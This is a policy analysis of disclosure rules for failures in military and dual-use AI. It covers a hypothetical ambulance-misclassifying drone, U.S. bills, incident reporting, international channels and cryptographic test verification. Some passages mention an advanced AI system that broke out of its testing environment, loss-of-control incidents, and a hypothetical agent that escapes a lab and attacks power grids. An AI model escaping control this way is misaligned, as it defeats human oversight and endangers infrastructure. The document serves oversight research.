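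## Proposals for disclosing test failures in defence systems

When investigators in the United States find that a system mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, the department that uses it largely decides who else should know. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report a few decisions about autonomous weapons, and legislators proposed wider duties in 2026. A disclosure rule can fail if secrets leak, programme offices write flattering reports, committees have too much to read, or officials ignore the rule.

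### One test failure in three editions

Suppose a drone carries a classifier that marks military trucks for an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on as possible targets. Testers show it 700 new images of ambulances. It mislabels 2 of the 400 taken in good light as military trucks (0.5 per cent). It makes the same mistake with 54 of the 300 taken in low sun (18 per cent), because glare hides the red crosses. The analysts accept 30 of those 54 labels, so together the analysts and the classifier mistake 10 per cent of the ambulances in low sun for military trucks.

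The testers could report this in three editions, each with the same verdict but a different level of detail.

| Item | Public edition | Legislators' edition | Classified edition | Value to an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Failed; unsafe for choosing targets in some light | Same | Same | Low |
| Error rate | One ambulance in ten mistaken for a truck in the worst light | 54 of 300 in low sun, 2 of 400 in good light; analysts accepted 30 of the 54 | Results by sun angle, distance and confidence score | Low for the totals, high for the breakdown |
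| Cause | Withheld until the repair | Glare hides the markings | Test images and the features that misled the classifier | High |
| Use | In service, with restrictions | Number of drones, who approved them and what that person knew | Units and locations | High for locations |
| Repair | Date of the next test | Cost and share of drones updated | Update date for each unit | High until the last update |
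| Other users | Whether the maker has warned them | Which services and allies | Versions and contacts | Moderate |

The fault makes the classifier label ambulances as trucks, so it does not directly help an enemy hide a truck. But an enemy who knew the exact sun angle could send ambulances past a drone at the right moment to provoke a strike and then publicise the deaths. Knowing which features mislead the classifier would also help the enemy design a disguise. The repair could create another weakness. If the developers train the classifier to rely more on red crosses, an enemy could paint red crosses on its trucks. Testers should therefore also count trucks labelled as ambulances, and that figure should appear only in the classified edition.

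A programme office could hide the failure without falsifying anything. If it tested 1,900 ambulance images in good light and only 100 in low sun, it would expect about 28 errors in total and could report an error rate of 1.4 per cent. The public edition should therefore give the worst result among the conditions in which the military plans to use the system, and somebody outside the programme should write that edition. In 2022 the armed services chose what to withhold from the test office's public edition, which left out the results for a Marine helicopter.

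More readers mean more chances of a leak. A leak of the legislators' edition would reveal that the drones have trouble in low sun, but not the angles, the images or which units are still waiting for the repair. Such a leak would do real harm, but much less than letting Congress pay for more drones without knowing that they failed.

### Waivers for autonomous weapons

Current law deals mainly with permission to build and use weapons, and much less with how well they perform. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, requires senior officials to review such weapons. The deputy defense secretary can waive a review for "urgent military need", but Toh and Ayoub point out that the directive does not define this term.

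Congress has added reporting duties one at a time, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys, including those with waivers.

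The third duty, in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (reproduced by AGORA), requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The section sets no penalty for a late or missing notice, and does not itself require anyone to publish the notices.

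A waiver can outlast its expected end without a new notice. Basumallik and colleagues therefore suggest requiring an update whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date. This would add little to the committees' reading, because waivers should be rare.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that key guidance must then be reviewed every year. The notification law also covers "any successor directive", so the duty to report waivers would continue under a new version. But if the new version required fewer reviews, there would be fewer waivers to report, and Congress would then depend on the briefing about the change.

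None of this would reveal the ambulance failure. The drone suggests targets to an analyst rather than attacking them by itself, so it needs neither a senior review nor a waiver of one.

### The October 2024 framework and its replacement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024 with a detailed framework, came closer to covering such a system. It left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive, but Toh and Ayoub concluded that the memorandum seemed to apply to AI that identifies targets. Agencies had to keep a list of "high-impact" uses, test them and assess their risks.

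Most of the results would have stayed inside the agencies, which did not have to show the list to Congress. Officials overseeing AI had to report each year to the head of their own agency, and had to publish those reports only to the "greatest extent practicable". An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver lasted a year, but the officer could renew it indefinitely. A programme office under pressure to field the drone could easily have avoided the safeguards through a waiver that nobody outside the agency had to check.

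Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's. According to ExecutiveGov, it also replaced the "associated guidance", so the 2024 framework is apparently no longer in force. The White House described the old memorandum as a burden on the adoption of AI. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the new one tells agencies to respect rights but gives little information on how. The change has little effect on disclosure because the old rules required so little of it. The loss of required tests could matter more, because without them agencies may not find the failures they would need to report.

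Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for AI, in November 2024. The rules make named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and require higher-level approval for the riskiest projects. JSP 936 is an internal directive, not an act of Parliament, so it depends on superiors to enforce it and gives legislators no right to see a failed test. In the ambulance case, the result could reach someone with the power to stop the project, but that person would work for the ministry that wanted the drone.

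### Databases of military AI incidents

An incident database could record the ambulance failure directly. In spring 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed one for the whole Pentagon. It would cover near misses, exploitable weaknesses, and cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm, goes beyond its approved limits or performs much worse in realistic conditions. These criteria would include the ambulance test, even though nobody was hurt.

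A designated official would receive the reports, look for patterns and issue alerts. The official would also decide whether each problem needed a response at the local, programme or department level. For a department-wide problem, someone would have to write a plan and confirm that its measures were in place before units continued using the system. The draft would not always require proof that the measures worked. If the developers retrained the ambulance classifier and testers found 3 errors in 300 new low-sun images, the true error rate could still be nearly 3 per cent.

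The draft would let service members, civilian staff and contractors report in good faith, and the Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". This protects people less than the safety privilege in aviation, because a commander could cite another reason for punishing the analyst who accepted the false alarms. The draft's ban on punishment also applies only to the Pentagon, so an engineer who reported a fault would need other whistleblower laws to protect her from her own company.

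The Pentagon has had problems with self-reporting before. In 2022 its Defense Innovation Unit reviewed worksheets on which AI companies described how they met its ethical principles. Toh and Ayoub report that companies often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check. The House draft would give the programme a way to obtain logs, system data and information about the model. This would make false or incomplete reports easier to detect if staff had time to read the logs.

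*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill also included an incident database, which would cover near misses. The committee's draft set more detailed rules for autonomous weapons than the House version, which left more to the Pentagon.

Two Democratic senators proposed separate bills in June. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the test office run the database. The office is independent of the officials who buy weapons, but it has lost much of its staff. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set the shortest deadlines.

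| Rule | Who reports what | To whom and how fast | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver law, in force | The defense secretary reports each waiver | Congressional defence committees, within 30 days | None stated |
| House Armed Services Committee draft | Pentagon staff and contractors report failures, near misses and weaknesses | A Pentagon official, promptly; Congress gets a yearly summary from 2027 to 2031 | For department-wide problems, measures must be in place before use continues |
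| Gillibrand's bill | Suppliers of frontier models report security breaches and dangerous behaviour | The Pentagon, within 72 hours or 7 days; the armed services committees, within another 7 days | None stated; the duty is a term of the contract |
| Schiff's bill | The defense secretary reports serious incidents and systems that break the rules | Six congressional committees, every six months | The Pentagon must stop using systems that fail a first review |

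Gillibrand's bill would also require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a high-consequence type of AI, and to summarise the tests. In extraordinary circumstances, it could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. Of these proposals, only this one would give legislators test results before soldiers relied on the system. But the notice covers a "category" of application, so if Congress had already heard about AI that recommends targets, the Pentagon might not have to report a new classifier or a retrained version, although either could fail in new ways.

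Schiff's bill would require realistic testing regardless of how the Pentagon buys a weapon or whether the test office oversees it. This would close the gap that auditors found in the Pentagon's fast purchasing route. Some systems that only identify targets would be exempt from the bill's design and approval rules, but not from its testing rules.

The bill's penalty could encourage false certification. The secretary would have to certify that each system in use complied, and stop using any he could not certify. During a war, he would have a strong reason to certify a system that commanders relied on, whatever the tests had shown. The bill also makes the rule unclear by asking for a plan that may justify "continued use" of a system he has just had to stop using. An honest official would find it easier to impose a limited restriction, such as a ban on targeting with the drone when the sun is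 low.

### Too many reports

Schiff's bill would produce five regular reports a year, each for six committees. Gillibrand's bill could produce far more, because its list of incidents includes attempts by foreign adversaries to get into AI systems. A large AI company may face such attempts every day. If it reported each one and the Pentagon passed each report on within a week, Congress could miss a notice about misidentified ambulances among hundreds about failed break-ins.

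A better rule would require immediate notice to Congress only when people have died or testers have found a dangerous fault in a system already in use. Everything else could go into a summary. The summary should give both the number of reports and the number of tests or hours of use, because otherwise the systems of the service that reports most honestly will look the most dangerous.

Common measurements would make the summaries easier to read. A 2025 law already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues note that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool used by 50 specialists might not count. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a process for putting new commercial models on the Pentagon's networks within 30 days of their public release,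 which would leave little time for testing.

In Just Security, Ashley Deeks, who wrote *The Double Black Box*, proposed that Congress build its own expertise through a joint committee on AI with permanent staff and a national security subcommittee. Staff who had read ten reports on classifiers would know to ask about lighting conditions. But the armed services committees control the defence bill and might not heed a joint committee's warnings. The new staff would help most if they also worked directly for the existing committees.

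### Deeks's other remedies

Deeks would prefer a law that sets a full procedure for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the procedure for covert action, which requires the president to approve operations and inform selected legislators. If Congress could not agree on that, she would at least require regular reports. Existing models include the reports that presidents send within 48 hours of using force and the annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance. For an AI system in constant use, annual reports would be better suited to routine figures, and reports within 48 hours to serious failures.

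She also wants government lawyers to be involved early enough to influence which data a system uses, and several agencies to review each high-risk tool. A reviewer from another agency has less to lose if the ambulance test delays the drone. But these reviewers all work for the same president, and outsiders may never learn that they objected.

Deeks wants outsiders to have access too. One way is to give security clearances to independent engineers, as the Air Force did with the RAND analysts. In the ambulance case, they could check whether the test images matched the light crews would fly in. They would need the full classified edition, so each reviewer would add some risk of a leak. A small panel would limit that risk, but it would be of little use if the programme office chose its members or if those members could not take objections to Congress.

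Deeks also considers two less usual overseers, allies and technology companies, which have information the government needs and often have their own secrecy obligations. Their power is limited. Taiwan and Ukraine have declined to discuss problems with American drones that they use or might need. Liang describes how the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models.

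Trump's memorandum may weaken companies further. According to the White House, it directs agencies to ensure that nobody can disable or change an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. This is reasonable because an unannounced update could introduce a new fault during a battle. But if the maker of the ambulance classifier discovered the problem first, it could not switch off the feature without persuading the Pentagon. A rule requiring the company to inform Congress as well would therefore matter more.

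The CNAS model practices offer a simpler way to limit official discretion. They recommend that test plans set out how the results will reach everyone with a stake in them. If testers write the distribution list before testing begins, the programme office can't quietly shorten it after a bad result.

### Secrecy that ends with the repair

Some details in the classified edition need to stay secret only temporarily. Suppose 300 drones carry the faulty classifier and the Air Force can update 20 a week, so that updating them all takes 15 weeks. Once the updates are finished and testers have checked the new version, the government could publish the cause of the fault and its connection with low sun so that other developers could look for the same problem. The camera's resolution and the drones' locations might have to stay secret for longer.

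A rule that ties disclosure only to the repair is easy to abuse, because a programme could leave one old drone in a warehouse without the update and keep the report secret for years. A fixed term avoids this but might expire while troops are still exposed to the fault. A better rule would combine the two, making the details public once testers had checked the repair on every drone in use, or after a year if that came first, unless an official outside the programme signed a specific reason for a short extension.

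Gillibrand's bill takes a similar approach to permission to field weapons. Congress would have to approve certain autonomous weapons by name, and each approval would expire after three years. To renew it, the secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits. Just as this permission would lapse if no one acted, details of test failures should be published unless the programme office acts to keep them secret.

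### When officials do not comply

All these rules depend on officials who may miss deadlines or decide that an exception applies. Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 2026. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign of whether it existed. The law did not require the Pentagon to disclose this, so its silence was not a violation.

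Congress can withhold part of an office's budget until a report arrives. It can also make something the Pentagon wants conditional on reporting, as Gillibrand does with permission to field weapons. Either method works better than an order with no consequence, but Congress first has to notice that a report is missing. A public list of due dates would let anyone check without revealing anything about a weapon.

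The House and Senate committees have negotiated a combined defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Myers (2026) presents it as an attempt to rein in Hegseth in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*. The U.S. House of Representatives' version has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", apparently in response to the removal of the office's old reports from public view.

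A duty to post reports depends on the official who controls the website. Congress could protect the public edition by requiring the test office to send it simultaneously to a second publisher outside the Pentagon, such as the Government Accountability Office. A defense secretary could still try to stop the office from writing an honest report, but could no longer keep a finished one from the public by removing it from the Pentagon's website.

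## Proposals for dual-use AI models and for sharing between states

Armed forces now use AI models that anyone can buy. For example, American staff reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war, while companies and students used other versions of it for ordinary work. Such a model is dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. Civilian safety laws can therefore make public some test results about software that the Pentagon depends on, even if the Pentagon publishes nothing.

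### Test results that companies must publish

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks describing how they measure and limit the dangers of their models. The rules differ more on whether developers must also publish what they find.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) send a detailed report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. They publish a summary only if this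 is needed to assess or reduce risks.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in July 2026, would require developers to publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment by the time they release a model. Developers could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they would have to describe the kind of information they had removed, give a reason, and send the complete version to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Readers would at least know what kind of information was missing, whereas the public saw only the title of the F-35 audit that the Pentagon withheld.

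A company could still choose easy tests. The July bill therefore requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. Developers could require auditors to read sensitive material on site, without taking notes or copies. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. That organisation would send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The public would not see these reports, because the bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation.

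### Incident reports that only officials read

The rules are much more restrictive about incidents.

| Rule | Test results the public sees | Who receives incident reports | What others learn about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments | California's emergency services office, within 15 days | An anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Similar summaries | A new state office, within 72 hours | A yearly report from that office |
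| EU code | Summaries where necessary | The AI Office and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No routine publication |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Results of each assessment and a yearly audit, both with redactions | The under secretary, within 72 hours | An anonymised yearly report to Congress and the president from 2028 |

When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced it, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said in a statement from the Office of Congressman Obernolte that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes injury or major property damage. The July bill would cover any loss of control, so the company would have had to report the escape even if it harmed nobody.

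But the bill would have required the under secretary to limit access to the reports to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could have asked to receive them, but Congress would have received only combined figures without company names. A hospital that read of three losses of control in a year could not have told whether its own supplier was involved.

California's legislature was similarly cautious and exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. That may be enough for an official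 to decide whether to investigate, but it would rarely help another developer find the same fault.

If a model escapes through a flaw in software that several companies use to isolate their tests, those companies need to know within days. The reporting section of the July bill would not require the under secretary to warn them. Companies could warn one another, but competitors that exchange information or coordinate their plans may worry about breaking antitrust law. Representative Bob Latta's amendment to the annual defence bill would exempt good-faith exchanges about AI security risks, though a company might still hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to its rivals.

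A dangerous test result can matter before any incident occurs. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Congressman Nathaniel Moran, describes a bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary. California's SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would also give officials summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use only internally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the California requirement.

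These summaries partly address a complaint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups made in a September 2026 letter to the Senate. The groups wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what the models could do. Confidential summaries would inform a few officials, but most lawmakers and the public would still depend on the companies for information.

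### What the rules leave out about military use

The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model helping with a weapon such as a biological or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". California's law has the same exclusion, according to Counsel Stack. So do Illinois's SB 315 and a bill on the New York State Senate's website that appears to amend the RAISE Act.

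This exclusion is narrower than a general military exemption. A company that sells a model to both the Pentagon and the public must still publish its safety assessments, but they need not cover harm from lawful military use. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150 people, three times the threshold. Even if a frontier model had contributed, the strike would probably not count, because people apparently approved it and the exclusion would apply unless the strike was unlawful. The exclusion does not mention allied armies, so a developer might have to consider what those armies could do with the same model.

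The July bill also makes some incidents reportable no matter who is using the model, including theft of its weights and any loss of control. If a model escaped its limits on a Pentagon network, its developer would have to report the escape after learning of it. But the developer might never find out, because the Pentagon would hold the computer logs and could classify them.

A separate clause would affect military versions more directly by letting a company delay the public report on a model supplied under confidentiality rules for reasons of security or national security. The company could wait until it first supplied the model without those rules. A version built only for classified work might never be supplied that way, so its report might never be published. The under secretary would receive the report immediately, but the clause does not require anyone to tell the armed services committees.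 The advance notice in Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would partly fill this gap.

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general model to everyone must still comply, but a targeting system built on that model is exempt.

### Government approval and government testers

Two bills from late 2026 would give officials more power over releases. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The public would learn little from approval, because every new model on the market would have it. Buyers would learn more if the regulator also published the conditions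 it imposed and the models it refused.

The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes incident reporting, more transparency and civil penalties. Government testers would see failures that a company's summary might omit. But their results would be government records, which the government could classify, as it has classified its process for testing hacking abilities. A disclosure rule is therefore more important if the government runs the tests. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside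 safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, Congress could oversee a decision to block a model even if the test behind it was not published. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, which would rule out the kind of informal, secret intervention that the NSA has denied making.

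The July version would also have barred states from imposing new requirements that developers report incidents or hire auditors. That clause was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, would leave stronger state laws in place. Like the other two bills, it has not become law.

### Telling a rival about an accident

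After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel would be most useful when one country could mistake an accident in the other for an attack.

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and started breaking into Chinese power companies, China might conclude that the American government had ordered the attack, and retaliate. The United States could promptly explain the accident, identify the computers the agent was using and tell Chinese engineers how to block it. China would learn something about the model's abilities, but its engineers could already see much of this in their own networks. The loss of secrecy would therefore be small compared with the danger of a conflict.

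Ordinary test failures are harder to share. If the Pentagon told China that a targeting program confused ambulances with trucks when the sun was low, China could exploit the fault, and the United States would gain nothing unless China disclosed something equally useful. Similarly, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents does not cover worrying test results.

A government could also lie. If it had ordered an attack, it might use the channel to call the attack an accident. After a real accident, it might stay silent to avoid paying for the damage or revealing a secret model. It might exaggerate a danger in its own research to persuade a rival to slow down. Even after an accident as visible as Chernobyl, Soviet experts misled other governments about its cause.

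The receiving government should therefore give more weight to help that an attacker would not want to provide than to an apology. Suppose, using invented figures, that China thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the United States would apologise after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks, an apology raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the United States would provide a working way to stop the agent after 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, receiving one raises the probability from 50 to 94 per cent. This is why the channel should carry technical details that engineers can try at once.

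### Agreements among many states

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a broader agreement in 2027, the "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Rivals would gain little from learning that a chatbot had given dangerous advice, but details of how a stolen model had got past its safeguards could help them a great deal. The compact's value for military safety would depend on whether governments had to disclose their own incidents as well as those of companies.

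The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a military system's life. It also commits states to release "appropriate information" about how they implement its measures, but each state decides what is appropriate and nobody checks. Rivals therefore learn almost nothing that a government wants to hide. Legislators in an endorsing state can still ask their defence ministry what it has published. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration in 2023.

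States could exchange their testing practices without sharing the results. The measures listed in the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* include shared datasets, shared evaluations and joint attempts to make systems fail. China could use American methods to make its weapons more reliable. The United States has some reason to want that, because a Chinese air-defence system that mistook an airliner or an American patrol aircraft for a missile could start a crisis. But better testing could also help Chinese weapons hit their targets in a war. The Pentagon has already published its testing manual, so discussing the same general methods with China would reveal little more.

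In a more ambitious exchange, each state would test its own systems on a common set of images of ambulances, hospital ships and airliners, and report how often the systems mistook these for military targets. A state could cheat by training on the images, testing a better system than the one it had fielded, or inventing a score. Cryptography can make some of this cheating harder.

### Committing to a secret result

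A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 binary digits. Anyone with the file can recalculate its hash almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An agency can therefore publish the hash of a secret file now and prove later that it has not changed the file.

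Suppose an agency tests a classifier on 700 images of ambulances. The pass mark is no more than 14 mistakes, and the classifier makes 56. The agency puts the images, the pass mark, the result and a long random number into one file, and publishes only the file's hash. Two years later, after repairing the classifier, it releases the file. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If an official had changed 56 to 10, or moved the pass mark to 60, the hashes would not match.

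The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an enemy who already had the images and the pass mark would be missing only the number of mistakes, from 0 to 700. The enemy could make 701 files, hash each one and find the match in seconds. With a secret random number of 256 binary digits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible files for each result, far too many to try.

The matching hash proves that nobody altered the file after the agency published the hash, but not that the result was true. The agency could also have chosen the pass mark after seeing the score. To prevent this, it should publish one hash of the images, pass mark and model version before the test, and another that includes the result afterwards. Even with both hashes, the test could still be misleading, for example if nearly all the images show ambulances in good light.

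A hash also doesn't show whether the agency ran other tests. Suppose a poor classifier has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test, and the agency runs ten independent tests. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The agency could publish the hash from a successful test and never mention the failures. A public register would help if the agency had to enter every test before running it and eventually release every file, because missing files would then be obvious. But the agency could still run rehearsals without entering them, so inspectors would also need to examine computer logs and question staff.

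The agency can let someone check the result without releasing all the images. It can hash each image together with the classifier's answer and a random number unique to that entry, then combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the agency prove that an entry was in the original file by revealing about ten other hashes, while the other images stay secret. An inspector could choose 50 of the 700 entries at random and rerun the classifier on them. If the agency had falsified 70 answers, the inspector would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

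### Checking a test without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. An agency could publish a hash of its classifier and use such a proof to show that this exact classifier made 56 mistakes on a given set of images, without disclosing the classifier's internal settings. The proof would expose an invented score, which a hash alone would not do.

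*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto, Jain and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this method on several kinds of model, using public test data and private model settings. The main difficulty is the computing required. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes of computing to prove that a language model with 13 billion internal settings had processed an input correctly. At that rate, proofs for 700 test questions would take about a week on the same equipment, which is slow but acceptable for a test that a government runs once before fielding a system. Frontier models are much larger and would need much more computing, unless the methods improved.

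Secure computing hardware is faster. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it ran. One government could load its secret model into the enclave, another could load its secret test, and both would see only the score. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial of a version of this by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The partners used an old public model and public biology questions, so the trial showed that the process could work but not that it could withstand a hostile intelligence service.

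An intelligence service would have physical access to any computer in its own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from secure areas on Intel and AMD chips and could forge the signed statements. Rival governments would therefore need to choose and guard the computers together, and probably destroy them after the test. That could be practical for a few important tests a year, but not for every software update.

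These methods check only what happens inside a computer. In the ambulance test, a proof could show which false labels the classifier gave the analysts, but someone would still have to watch the analysts to know whether they behaved as they would in combat.
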